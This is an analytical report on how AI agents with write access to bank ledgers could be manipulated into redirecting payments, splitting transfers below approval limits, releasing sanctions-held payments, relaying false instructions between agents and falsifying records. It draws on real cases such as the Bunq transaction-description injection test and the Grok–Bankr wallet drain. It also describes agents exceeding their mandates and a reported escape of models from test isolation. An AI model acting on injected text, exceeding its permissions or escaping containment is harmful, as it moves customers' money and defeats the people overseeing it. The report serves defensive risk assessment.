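# Sabotage of bank ledgers through manipulated AI agents: threat scenarios and controls

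## Core ledgers, autonomous agents and what manipulation means

A core ledger is the authoritative record of a financial institution's accounts and balances, together with the software that updates it. If a bank's ledger shows €500 in a customer's account, the bank owes that customer €500, and no cash is set aside in the customer's name to check the record against. Banks have long let ordinary software write to these records under fixed rules. More recently they have begun to give some of their work to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, uses tools to carry out a series of actions it chooses. An agent with write access (permission to change records or start transactions) can move money or alter the record of who owns it. Anyone who can steer such an agent gains some of that power without having a password to the ledger.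 Sabotage through a manipulated agent means deliberately using that power to do damage, whether by false entries, destroyed records or harmful payments.

### How a payment becomes ledger entries

In double-entry bookkeeping, a bank records every transaction as debits and credits with equal totals. The money a bank holds is its asset, and a customer's balance is a debt it owes. A debit increases an asset or reduces a debt, and a credit does the reverse. A bank "credits" a customer's account when money comes in because it now owes the customer more.

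Suppose €500 arrives from another bank for a customer named Weber, but the sender has mistyped the account number. The receiving bank has the money but does not yet know whose it is.

| What happens | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| The money arrives and the number matches nobody | The bank's account at the central bank, €500 | Suspense account, €500 |
| Someone finds the right number | Suspense account, €500 | Weber's account, €500 |

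Each line is a posting, an entry that changes balances. The suspense account holds items until their correct destination is known. After the second posting its balance is zero again, and the bank has €500 more at the central bank and owes Weber €500 more.

Weber's account is one of perhaps millions of customer accounts. The general ledger, from which the bank draws up its balance sheet, shows their combined balance as a single line, alongside lines for loans, cash, income and the suspense balances. Payee records hold the names and account numbers to which customers or the bank send money, but no balances. Changing a payee's account number moves no money immediately, but the next payment to that payee goes to the new account.

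Payment networks are outside the bank's ledger. They carry instructions between banks and settle what the banks owe each other, often through accounts at the central bank. If a mistake stays inside the ledger, the bank can cancel its effect by adding a reversing entry, which leaves the original in place. A payment that has left the bank is harder to reverse. Once settlement is final, the bank cannot revoke the payment without the recipient's cooperation or a legal process, even if it corrects its own records.

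Double entry does not catch a payment credited to the wrong customer. If a clerk credits Weber's €500 to a Mr Weiss, the debits still equal the credits, the suspense account still clears and the total of customer deposits is still right. The mistake shows up only when someone compares the entries with an independently kept record, such as the sending bank's message. Accountants call this comparison reconciliation.

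### How an agent causes a posting

The standing example here is an invented payment-repair agent. In the payments trade, "repair" means fixing payments that automatic processing could not complete, like Weber's. The agent handles 4,000 items a day. It amends payee details and posts corrections of up to €10,000 without approval. Staff do not check every item by hand because, at three minutes each, that would take 200 staff hours a day.

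The nearest real counterpart reported in the press is probably an agent at the US bank BNY that validates payment instructions. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report of June 2025, described it as having no broad access to company-wide information. An agent can validate an instruction without changing it, so it is unclear from the article whether BNY's agent can write any data.

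When Weber's payment reaches the invented agent, the program around the language model gathers the bank's standing instructions, the payment message, some customer records and perhaps a note from the sending bank, and passes them to the model as text. The model responds with more text. If the response names a tool and its values in an agreed format (post a correction, debit suspense, credit this account, €500), the program turns it into a request and sends it to the ledger under the agent's login. The ledger software checks that both accounts exist, the totals match and the login has the necessary permission, then posts the entry. The program returns the result to the model as text, and the cycle repeats until the item is closed.

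A conventional program with a login, not the model, accesses the ledger, and that login's permissions limit what the agent can do, whatever text the model produces. Ward, a panellist in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, pointed out that corporate treasury systems already give software limited, logged authority to move money. But in a conventional payment program, a programmer wrote the rule beforehand, and an auditor can read it. The agent's choice comes from a model processing the text it has just received, some of it written by strangers.

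Language models do not reliably separate instructions from data. A model takes in a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and calculates the next token from all of them together. Developers place markers around the operator's instructions and train the model to give those instructions precedence over other text, such as the contents of an email. This training makes the model less likely to follow a command buried in the email, but does not guarantee that it will ignore the command, because the model processes the instructions, the markers and the email in the same calculation.

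Database programmers solved a similar problem by fixing the command first and passing in outside data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models have no equally strong separation between instructions and data. Even with one, payment repair would be difficult, because a note from the sending bank correcting an account number is data that should change what the agent does. Whether the agent should act on the note depends on who really wrote it, which cannot be determined from the wording.

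### Ways to manipulate an agent

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker writes to the model himself, for instance as an employee who can chat with the repair agent. In the indirect form, he puts the text in data the agent reads while working, such as an invoice, an email or the reference line of a payment, so he needs no account on the bank's systems. The agent makes the harmful change with its own write access, and the control that failed is the one that should have compared the requested change with an independent source.

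Some agents also keep notes from one task to the next. If an attacker plants a false note saying that a supplier has changed banks, it can affect every later payment to that supplier, long after the message that planted it is no longer visible. Poisoned reference documents work in much the same way, but through material the bank itself supplies, such as a procedure manual, a list of approved payees or a file of past cases. This route suits an insider, because permission to edit a shared folder is usually much easier to get than permission to post to the ledger.

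A compromised tool is a program the agent calls that returns false results or does something other than its stated function. The attacker may not have to trick the model. If an account-lookup service returns the wrong holder's name, a model that follows its instructions perfectly will still request the wrong posting, and a filter that searches incoming messages for suspicious commands will find nothing.

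Regulators have started to list such risks. In June, the Financial Stability Board (2026), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, published 12 proposed practices for AI in finance for comment. In *Response to Consultation*, Stephen T, a fraud practitioner, summarised the agent risks in the FSB's report as unauthorised actions, erroneous actions, data breaches, disruption to connected systems, limits on oversight, and memory poisoning. This list mixes causes with effects. Memory poisoning is a way to attack an agent, while an unauthorised or erroneous action is a result, and the same action can have different causes.

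### Sabotage, fraud, error and overreach

If the repair agent moves €9,000 from suspense to the wrong customer's account, there are several possible explanations. A saboteur may have planted false text to corrupt the records, without caring who received the money. A fraudster may have planted the same text because he controls the receiving account. It may have been an honest error, where someone entered a wrong digit or the model confused two similar names. Or the agent may have exceeded its instructions without anyone prompting it, for example by finding the right account closed and crediting a relative's account so that it could mark the item as done.

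This last kind requires no attacker. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity analyst quoted by Scripps News, describes a rogue agent as one that works on its assigned task in a way its developer did not anticipate. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* describes a hypothetical shopping agent that finds its user's credit card has no available credit and moves money out of the user's bank account to complete the purchase. *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, a law-firm briefing in the National Law Review, also lists "mandate violations", where an agent exceeds what its customer agreed to, separately from prompt injection.

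It can be hard to tell which of these has happened. An account called aixbt, which purported to be an AI agent trading cryptocurrency, lost about 55.5 ether, worth roughly $100,000. According to Protos' *'AI' crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*, the account posted that it "got baited" into sending the money. A person affiliated with the project denied that anyone had tricked the agent and said an intruder had got into a dashboard and queued two malicious replies. The account also appears to have understated the loss as 30 ether. Whichever version is right, an agent's own explanation of a bad transaction is poor evidence of the cause.

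The same controls often have to cover all four cases, mainly because a bank must allow or stop a posting before anyone knows which case applies. The €10,000 limit caps each correction whether it results from malice or a misread name, though 4,000 corrections at the limit would total €40 million in a day. A second person's approval and reconciliation also work regardless of motive. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports a Financial Stability Board warning that likewise doesn't depend on the cause: agents could stray from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to step in quickly. One proposed remedy is human approval for transactions above certain thresholds.

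Controls designed for errors and fraud only partly cover sabotage, however. Randomly checking one entry in a hundred gives a decent estimate of how often a common clerical error occurs, but it has about a 90% chance of missing all of ten deliberately false entries (0.99 to the tenth power). A saboteur who knows the approval limit will also keep below it. Fraud investigators can usually trace the money to somebody who gained, but sabotage may leave no such person if the false amounts are scattered across the accounts of people who had no part in it. A bank that inherits its controls from error-checking or fraud detection therefore still has to assess how well they work against an opponent who understands them and is not seeking money.

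### How many agents can write to a ledger

Published adoption figures are not enough to answer this question. The most widely circulated ones, which Reuters quoted in June 2026, come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). The Centre surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026, and 52% reported active adoption of agentic AI. This includes 23% at the survey's two more mature stages, "scaling" and "transforming", and 29% still piloting. Adoption was higher among financial technology companies (57%) than among traditional institutions (45%).

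"Adoption" is a broad term here. The university's own summary, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), describes the same 52% as "experimenting" with agents. The firms took part voluntarily and assessed themselves. Of these, 129 had 50 or fewer employees, and only 19 had more than 50,000. More than half of the firms spent under $100,000 a year on all AI.

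These percentages count firms, regardless of what their agents are permitted to do. A firm whose agent drafts replies to customers counts the same as one whose agent posts corrections to the ledger. Process automation was the most common use of AI in the survey, with 79% of firms at least piloting it, but that category would include both payment repair and sorting the post.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a letter of 1 April that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI, including agents, in a way that would present systemic risk (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). She expected the risks to grow, potentially rapidly. Systemic risk means danger to the financial system as a whole, which a badly corrupted ledger at one bank might not cause. Her assessment is therefore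 compatible with some banks having already given agents write access. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for system-wide threats, had asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets, and the Bank was planning a new survey of AI use with the Financial Conduct Authority during 2026.

The newest account of banks' own agents is a Reuters report from November 2026, published in Hindustan Times as *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* and based largely on unnamed sources. According to the report, all the major US banks use agents, including for payments and transactions. Several tightened their controls after OpenAI models escaped isolation during testing in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. The banks' measures included separating agents from critical systems, restricting their credentials,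 limiting how long they can work and keeping passwords and activity records out of their reach. The sources said no bank had been hit by such an incident.

This is better evidence than the survey that agents work close to money at large institutions. The decision to pull them back from critical systems suggests that some had been closer to those systems than their banks now want. But the report does not mention ledgers or name a bank whose agents can post to one, and it is still unknown how common write access is.

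### Customers' agents are a separate matter

Most news about AI agents and banks in autumn 2026 concerned agents that belong to customers. A customer gives an assistant their online banking username and password, and the assistant logs in as the customer. It can then do what the customer can do, such as see balances, pay bills and transfer money. It cannot post a correction from a suspense account or amend another customer's payee records, but a bank's own repair agent can do both for any item in its queue.

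A bank's systems cannot distinguish an agent that uses a customer's password from the customer, and the agent leaves no separate audit trail, according to the National Law Review briefing. In contrast, a bank can give its own agent a separate identity and log every action under it. Even so, Hindustan Times reports that banks are studying how to detect an internal agent that starts using a human employee's credentials.

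Meta launched an assistant called Muse in September 2026, and within weeks several large US institutions had restricted customers' agents. The National Law Review briefing sets out what four of them did:

| Institution | Restriction | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No outside agents inside customer accounts (announced 13 October) | Read-only data through approved intermediaries |
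| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents (16 October) | Is developing connections that show information but cannot move money |
| Citigroup | No agent logins or direct transactions (16 October) | Limited read-only access through certain intermediaries |
| Wells Fargo | No outright block; new terms from 24 November treat whatever an agent does as authorised by the customer | Agents, at the customer's own risk |

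Bank of America is limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it works out who is liable for payments they authorise, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*. It wants a human to approve money leaving an account. Morgan Stanley also blocks outside agents, although its spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. The broker Robinhood, by contrast, offers accounts meant for agents, with separate funds, customer-set spending limits and a button that shuts the agent off.

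The restrictions do not measure how much harm agents have caused. The news site Axios reported that some agents had telephoned bank call centres or seemed to act beyond their users' instructions, but it gave no count of affected accounts and identified no confirmed losses. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* concludes that the reports do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers. An industry source quoted in Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* said such access is not automatically unauthorised when the account holder shared the login. Schwab's chief executive put the attempts his firm blocks in the "tens and twenties" each week, a small number for a broker of that size.

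The banks also have a commercial motive to block such agents. An agent could move idle cash from accounts that pay almost no interest to ones that pay more. The Paypers cites an estimate from Apollo's chief economist that paying 3% on their non-interest-bearing deposits would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo a combined $47 billion a year. The banks would have this motive even if every agent behaved perfectly, though it does not make the security concerns false.

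One story from this period, about an AI agent transferring $100,000, gets repeated as though it were a documented case. *The Good, The Bad, And The Ugly Of Banking AI* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker, describes an agent that changed a customer's password, altered which accounts could be used to approve transfers, and then sent the money elsewhere without the customer's full consent. The article calls this "one example" and gives no source. Scripps News also describes a $100,000 transfer as an example and attributes it to T.J. Marlin, who runs a company that builds controls for AI systems. In his version, the user hands over the credentials voluntarily. Neither version identifies a bank, a customer or a date. The steps are plausible enough for a bank to test its defences against, but the transfer does not belong in a count of incidents until a primary source confirms it.

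## Scenarios in which an agent is made to move money

A bank that gives an agent write access to payments must plan for at least four scenarios. Text in an invoice or payment reference can lead the agent to redirect a payment. An attacker can get the agent to move a large sum in payments small enough to avoid approval. An agent can release a payment the bank was holding, perhaps because of sanctions. And an agent with no payment rights can pass a false instruction to one that has them. For each scenario, the bank needs to know where the false text enters, which permission the agent uses, what ledger entries result, which control should have stopped it, how long the bank would take to notice, and whether it could recover the money.

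### A payment redirected by an invoice

Suppose a business customer, Brandt, orders a payment of €8,400 to a supplier, Keller, but leaves a digit out of the account number. The payment fails and goes to the payment-repair agent. Brandt has attached Keller's invoice, so the agent looks there for the right number. But an attacker has altered the invoice to show the number of his own account at another bank.

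The agent uses its permission to amend payee details. It doesn't need permission to send money because, in this example, the bank's payment software automatically sends any repaired payment with valid details.

| What happens | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt orders the payment, which fails | Brandt's account, €8,400 | Suspense account, €8,400 |
| The agent changes Keller's account number | No posting | No posting |
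| The payment software sends the money | Suspense account, €8,400 | The bank's account at the central bank, €8,400 |

The books balance, as they did when Weber's €500 went to Weiss, and Brandt's statement shows €8,400 paid to Keller. The only false item in the bank's records is an account number. The agent's €10,000 limit on corrections did not apply, and €8,400 would have been under it anyway.

The missing control is a check of the new account number against a source the attacker can't edit. Someone could call Keller on a phone number already on file, or the bank could ask the receiving bank whether the account is in Keller's name. A list of approved payees would also help. Comparing the ledger with the outgoing payment messages would not help, because both contain the same wrong account number.

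Keller will probably notice first, when the invoice is overdue. The invoice allows 30 days for payment, so that could be a month after the money left. By then the bank can only ask for the money back, and the attacker has had time to empty the account.

Fraudsters sent invoices with changed bank details long before AI agents existed, and clerks fall for them too. With an agent, the fraud can be harder for staff to detect. The security company Halborn, which sells reviews of such systems, describes an invoice whose visible details are all correct while hidden text directs an accounts-payable agent to pay another recipient. An employee who opened that invoice to check the agent's work would find nothing wrong with it.

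### What the bunq test showed

Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe the best-known test of this entry point in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*. Their company, Blue41, worked on the assistant in the app of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. (Blue41's current version of the write-up no longer names the bank.) They sent a transfer to a test target and put text for the assistant in the description field. The transfer in the demonstration was €0.02, not the one cent reported in headlines. The test did not move any money out of a customer's account.

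When the account holder asked for recent transactions, the app fetched the records, including the description, and passed them to the model. The assistant then displayed a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again. Because the message appeared inside the bank's own app and could refer to real transactions, it would be much more convincing than a phishing email.

The bank already had filters against prompt injection, but according to Blue41, they missed the text because it looked like ordinary transaction data when read by itself. Blue41 and the bank then confirmed that the bank's changes had fixed the vulnerability. Blue41 sells software that monitors agents' behaviour, so its argument that banks need such monitoring is partly a sales pitch, though its finding about the filters doesn't depend on that argument.

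The test showed that, for two cents, a stranger can get text to a bank's model through a field that a payment-repair agent would have to read constantly. It fell short of an attack on a core ledger. The published account does not describe the assistant posting any entries, and a thief would still have needed the customer to respond to the message.

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes an attack that comes closer to write access. The researchers used an invoice and payment references to compromise their own session at a business bank whose assistant could add payees. The bank fixed the flaw two days after they reported it.

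### Many small transfers below the threshold

To split a large sum, an attacker needs to influence a series of actions, so a lasting source of false text works better than a single message. In this scenario, an insider with permission to edit the procedure document that the repair agent consults adds a false rule about how to pay out large items.

A payment of €285,000 is in the suspense account because its account number doesn't match any customer. A human would have to approve a correction for the whole amount, but the agent has permission to post corrections of up to €10,000. It posts thirty, each debiting the suspense account by €9,500 and crediting a different account that the attacker controls. The corrections total €285,000, so the suspense account clears exactly. They also make up less than 1% of the agent's 4,000 items a day.

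A cumulative limit should have stopped this, provided it covered both the total the agent paid out of one item and the total it paid to one account. As an even simpler check, the ledger software could refuse to divide a misdirected payment without approval, since such a payment normally belongs to one recipient.

The company that was expecting €285,000 will probably ask about it within days. The attacker could gain time by taking €9,500 from each of thirty unrelated payments. Thirty customers would then complain separately, and staff might treat each shortfall as a routine mistake. Reversing entries can restore the money while it stays in accounts at the same bank, but the attacker has no reason to leave it there.

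None of the documented cases here follows this pattern. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents that buy, sell and pay, does include a related attack, in which an attacker splits payments to stay under an anti-money-laundering threshold. US rules, for example, require certain firms to report cash transactions above $10,000. The bank's €10,000 approval limit is an internal rule about corrections, which involve no cash, so software that looks for payments split to avoid legal thresholds could miss all thirty postings. The survey also finds that methods for monitoring agents over days or weeks, rather than one transaction at a time, are still immature.

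### Release of a held payment

Banks compare the names in payments with lists of sanctioned people and companies, and hold a payment when a name matches or nearly matches. Many matches are false because people share names, so someone has to check further evidence, such as a date of birth, and decide whether to release the payment. The work is repetitive, and a bank might well want to give it to an agent.

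An attacker submits a document with false identity details as evidence about a sanctioned person, and the agent uses its permission to mark the match as false and release the payment. For a €50,000 payment, the release debits the suspense account and credits the customer's account if the payment is incoming, or the bank's account at the central bank if it is outgoing. A legitimate release produces the same entries, and in both cases the amount is correct and the money goes where the payer intended.

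Separation of duties should stop a manipulated agent from moving money by itself. The agent may collect the evidence, but a compliance officer with a different login should release the payment. Halborn, however, describes payment agents that both check counterparties against sanctions and initiate the transfers, so an attacker has to manipulate only one decision-maker.

Withholding the release permission from the repair agent is not enough, because the agent can still amend payee details. An amended name may no longer match the screening list when the bank's software screens the payment again. The software also has to screen the original name, and any payment already on hold should stay on hold after an amendment.

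The bank could take months or years to discover the problem, since no customer is missing money. An auditor might pick the case for review, or the bank might screen old payments again with better information. The bank can reverse the credit and freeze the funds if they are still in the bank, but money that has gone to another bank is probably out of reach. In both cases the bank may already have broken sanctions law, and a reversing entry doesn't undo the breach.

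There appears to be no public case of a manipulated agent releasing a payment that breaches sanctions. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because neither the sender nor the recipient would have reason to report it.

### A false instruction passed from one agent to another

Suppose a bank divides the work between two agents. A correspondence agent reads customers' emails and has no write access. A payment agent can make payments but never sees the emails, and takes its requests from the correspondence agent. This separation looks like a sensible precaution.

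The attack begins with an email to the correspondence agent. If that agent accepts a false claim in the email and turns it into a tidy request, the payment agent receives text from another agent, with no sign that the content came from a stranger. The payment agent then uses its own permission to send money. The posting debits the customer's account and credits the bank's account at the central bank.

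The payment software should have required authorisation from the customer, such as a confirmation in the banking app, whatever the correspondence agent had written. Halborn recommends that agents sign their messages cryptographically. A signature proves which agent sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. This is a good defence against impostors, but a manipulated agent will put a valid signature on a false request.

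Adding more agents to approve the payment may not help much either. Mao and colleagues point out that if the approvers all run on the same language model, one attack might work on all of them. They also cite an experiment in which an injected instruction started in one compromised agent and copied itself from agent to agent through a network.

The customer may spot the missing money within days or at the next statement. Investigators then have to work back from the payment agent, whose records show a normal request from a permitted source. Once the payment is final, the bank is as unlikely to recover it as in the invoice case.

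### The Grok wallet

The documented loss closest to this last scenario happened in May 2026, outside the banking system. It involved Grok, an xAI chatbot that answers posts on the social network X, and Bankr, a service whose agent moves cryptocurrency on instructions written in ordinary language. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, so Grok had a wallet that nobody at xAI administered.

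According to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the attacker first identified a membership token in Grok's wallet that appears to have expanded what the wallet could transfer. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* adds that the attacker had sent the token to the wallet himself. He then posted a message to Grok, reportedly in Morse code, and Grok published a translation. Bankr's agent treated the translation as an order and sent 3 billion DRB tokens to the attacker. He deleted the message, and Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet* reports that nobody has recovered the exact text.

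OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at $150,000 to $200,000, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* puts it at about $200,000. BeInCrypto valued the tokens at about $174,000 at the time of the transfer, which is probably the most useful figure because the attacker sold them soon afterwards.

Bankr's developer said that 80% of the funds had come back. The remaining 20%, about $35,000 at BeInCrypto's valuation, was still in dispute when these accounts appeared. The parties also disagreed about why the attacker returned anything. A group from the DRB community said that he offered the 80% only after they had obtained his personal details. In every version, people recovered the money through pressure or negotiation rather than a technical control.

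An earlier version of Bankr's agent had the right control. It ignored all replies from Grok to stop one language model from passing injected instructions to another. The developers left this block out when they rewrote the agent, and added a stronger one after the theft. If the rule had been in the software that signs transfers, rewriting the agent would not have removed it. Similarly, rewriting a bank's agent can remove any rule that exists only in the agent and not in the ledger software.

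In other respects the wallet differed greatly from a core ledger. No second person had to approve the transfer, and no institution could post a reversing entry. According to BeInCrypto, a stranger widened the wallet's permissions by sending it a gift, whereas in a bank an administrator would have to grant them. The case is good evidence that one agent will act on another's manipulated output, but little evidence of how often this would succeed against a bank with ordinary payment controls.

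The security firm QuillAudits (2026) also lists a $170,000 Bankr loss among the hacks of May 2026. It classifies the loss under compromised keys but gives no details of the theft. A thief with a stolen key would not have needed to manipulate an agent, so this loss shouldn't count as an agent manipulation without better evidence.

In *0xfreysa/agent*, the programmer Simon Willison describes an older case, a game in November 2024 in which players paid to send messages to an agent called Freysa, trying to make it use its tool for releasing the prize money. The agent's code and instructions were public. It refused 481 times, and the 482nd message won about $45,000. The price per message had by then risen to $444.36, which must have discouraged some attempts. At the two cents Blue41 spent, 482 attempts would cost €9.64. A bank's agent might withstand many more attempts than Freysa did, or fewer,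 but the bank has to consider how many attempts it allows and how much each one costs the attacker.

### How well a general taxonomy fits

Mao and colleagues sort threats to commercial agents into five dimensions. All four scenarios have a place among them.

| Dimension | What it covers | Scenarios that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent integrity | Corruption of the agent's decisions through its inputs, training, tools or memory | All four |
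| Transaction authorisation | Credentials, spending limits, and checks that a transaction matches what the agent was meant to do | All four |
| Trust between agents | Identity, negotiation, collusion, and injections that spread from agent to agent | False instruction between agents |
| Market manipulation | Agents that move prices, or that an attacker tricks into trading the same way at once | None |
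| Regulatory compliance | Customer identity, money laundering, liability and audit trails | Held payment; split transfers in part |

This test is fairly easy to pass, because a scenario can belong to several dimensions and the first two cover almost any harmful payment. The market manipulation row is empty because none of the scenarios involves a market price, but a bank with a trading agent would need it.

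The survey's twelve "cross-layer attack vectors" are more specific, because each identifies where in the system an attack begins and where the harm appears, but they fit these scenarios less well. The redirected payment matches "prompt-to-transaction", in which injected text triggers a transfer. If the invoice contains a false account number but no instruction, "tool-to-reasoning", in which false data corrupts a decision, is arguably closer. Split transfers partly match the vector about laundering thresholds.

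The held payment has no good match among the survey's vectors. The nearest one involves a gap in regulation that makes laundering possible, but in the scenario the rule existed, and the hold worked until the agent lifted it. The survey discusses injections passed between agents in its text, but its vectors that start from a group of agents are about biased negotiation and colluding evaluators. The false instruction therefore also has to go under "prompt-to-transaction", which leaves out the feature that made it dangerous.

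The authors built the taxonomy for other systems, mainly blockchains and programs that pay each other over the internet, and put traditional payment rails outside its scope. To test whether other people would apply its layers consistently, they had two coders independently label 30 examples. Both coders gave complete labels for only 17. Their agreement on those 17 was high (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), which is encouraging, but the figure doesn't cover the other 13.

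The five dimensions are a reasonable checklist for finding scenarios a bank has forgotten, but they are less useful for ranking scenarios. The survey acknowledges that traditional payments differ in how reversible they are, but leaves the subject to later research. For a bank, this difference often determines how much a successful attack costs.

### Why some payments are harder to undo

An internal transfer is the easiest to undo, because the bank also keeps the recipient's account and can post a reversing entry without anyone else's permission. If the recipient has already spent the money, the entry may overdraw the account and leave the bank with a debt to collect.

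Card payments are fairly easy to reverse, even though they move money between banks. The shop gets an approval within seconds and the money later. If the cardholder disputes the payment, the cardholder's bank can claim the money back from the shop's bank under the card network's rules, which is called a chargeback. The shop's bank accepted these rules when it joined the network, so it has a duty to return the money, and it can usually recover the amount from the shop's later sales.

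Instant payments are designed to be final. The banks settle and the recipient can use the money within seconds, at any hour. A seller can hand over a car once an instant payment arrives because the buyer can't revoke it. If the buyer's bank could revoke it, the loss would fall on the seller, or on the seller's bank if the seller had already withdrawn the money. After a fraudulent instant payment, the sending bank can ask for a return, but the receiving bank will generally need its customer's consent or a legal basis to take the money, and the account may be empty by then.

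A token transfer has no receiving bank that could be asked to return the money. The network accepts any transfer with a valid signature and cannot detect that someone manipulated the agent that requested it. To undo the transfer, the recipient has to sign another one back to the sender. CryptoSlate lists counterparties, public pressure and law enforcement as the remaining routes to recovery. As a partial exception, issuers of some tokens can freeze balances.

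These differences matter most when discovery is slow. Brandt's €8,400 could become final in ten seconds, and Keller might take a month to complain. The bank can reverse the thirty internal credits of €9,500 while the money sits in its own accounts, but not once the account holders send it out by instant payment. A bank that classes the repair agent's corrections as low-risk because they are internal overlooks this possibility.

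Halborn proposes delaying payments before they become final, by holding those above a threshold, settling more slowly with new counterparties, and giving a second party time to object. An instant payment has to be delayed before the bank sends it. A delay helps only if someone acts during it. Holding Brandt's payment for an hour would help if someone rang Keller during that hour. Otherwise, the attacker would get the money an hour later.

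Whether the customer is compensated does not depend on whether the bank can recover the money. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* says customers who give their own agent a bank login are unlikely to get their money back from the bank if the agent misuses the account, and cites the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act. Brandt is in a better position, because Brandt ordered a payment to Keller and the bank's agent redirected it. The bank would probably have to refund Brandt. If so, it would debit €8,400 to its own losses, credit Brandt's account, and pursue the attacker at its own expense.

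## Scenarios in which an agent is made to falsify or destroy records

A redirected payment like Brandt's costs the bank €8,400 once, but a false record can keep causing losses for as long as staff and software rely on it. Suppose a manipulated agent posts an entry that wrongly takes €9,000 out of a small company's account on the 24th of the month. On the 25th, the company's wage payments and a loan instalment fail for lack of funds. The bank's software charges a fee and lowers the company's credit rating, and the bank's next report to its supervisor counts the loan as late. Once someone finds the false entry, a reversing entry gives back the €9,000, but staff still have to find and correct the fee, the rating and the report separately.

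The harm from a false record depends mostly on how many decisions rely on it before someone corrects it. A false entry that a clerk reverses the same afternoon costs the bank almost nothing, whereas the bank may never recover a stolen payment such as Brandt's €8,400. Five scenarios cover most of what an agent could do to a bank's records, and in four of them the false record could easily last for months.

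### A false entry that balances

An insider adds a forged note to the repair agent's queue, claiming that a misdirected payment of €9,000 belongs to a customer. The customer is an accomplice, and no such payment ever arrived. The agent is permitted to post corrections of up to €10,000, so it debits the suspense account by €9,000 and credits the accomplice.

In the split-transfer scenario, the attacker took €285,000 that had actually come in. Here the bank has received nothing but now owes the accomplice €9,000.

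Accountants test a ledger with a trial balance, a list of all account balances in which total debits should equal total credits. For a very simple bank with no loans or capital, the test would look like this:

| | Before | After the false entry | If someone then deletes only the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account at the central bank (debit) | €100,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Suspense account (credit) | €20,000 | €11,000 | €11,000 |
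| Customer deposits (credit) | €80,000 | €89,000 | €80,000 |
| Total debits | €100,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Total credits | €100,000 | €100,000 | €91,000 |

The false entry passes the trial balance, but deleting only its credit side would leave total credits €9,000 below total debits, and the check would fail. An agent normally couldn't do this through the ledger software, which rejects entries whose debits and credits differ. It would need permission to change the software's database directly. If it deleted both sides of a transaction, even a genuine one, the totals would still agree.

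The false entry leaves a trace in the suspense account. The bank still owes €20,000 to the people whose payments are waiting there, but the account shows only €11,000. If staff placed all the waiting payments, the account would be left with a €9,000 debit and no payment to explain it. But in a busy bank, new items arrive before the old ones leave, so the account never empties, and the shortfall can stay hidden until someone compares the balance with a list of the waiting items. The ledger software could have prevented the false entry by accepting a debit to suspense only if it matched a particular waiting payment.

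A saboteur who doesn't want the money could spread it among 225 strangers at €40 each. People rarely complain about finding an extra €40, so the bank would receive few of the customer complaints that expose most misdirected payments.

### A changed record that does harm when next used

In the invoice case, the payment went out as soon as the agent had changed the account number. An agent can also change the account details of a payee the customer won't pay for months, such as an insurer paid every January. When the premium goes to the attacker, nobody is likely to connect it with an email the agent read the previous March.

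The delay also gives the attacker time to defeat other checks. Calling Keller on a phone number already on file works only if that number is genuine. If the agent is allowed to change both phone and account numbers, the attacker can get it to change the phone number first and the account number a month later. Changing the postal address would similarly divert the customer's statements. The bank therefore needs to prevent the agent from editing the contact details used to verify its changes.

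Supervisors tested a version of this scenario before banks had such agents. The Bank of England based its 2022 cyber stress test on a "severe but plausible" case of corrupted data in retail payments. According to Financial Institutions News (2023), the hypothetical attacker had help from a malicious insider and changed payee data at two firms simultaneously to redirect payments. The test was voluntary and took place on paper, so it recorded only how firms expected to cope.

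One of its lessons was that firms need to consider how their emergency measures affect others. A bank that finds a few hundred altered payees could stop all outgoing payments until it has checked the rest, but its customers' employees would then go without wages. Another finding, according to Regulation Tomorrow, was that payment infrastructures are likely sources of clean data after such an incident.

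### An altered limit, interest rule or database structure

Suppose a bank lets an agent update the interest rates on its savings accounts from a price list. An insider edits the list, and the agent raises a rate from 2.0% to 2.1%. On €2 billion of savings, the bank overpays €2 million a year, or about €5,500 a day. Every interest posting debits the bank's expenses and credits its customers' accounts by the same amount, so the books still balance. If the rate were cut by 0.1 percentage points instead, a customer with €5,000 would lose €5 a year, and hardly anyone would notice.

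The failed control here is approval of the rate by someone who could see the original decision. The bank might find the error when it compares its interest costs with its budget, though a €2 million difference could look like ordinary variation. It would then have to recalculate the interest on every affected account and perhaps take money back from customers who had done nothing wrong.

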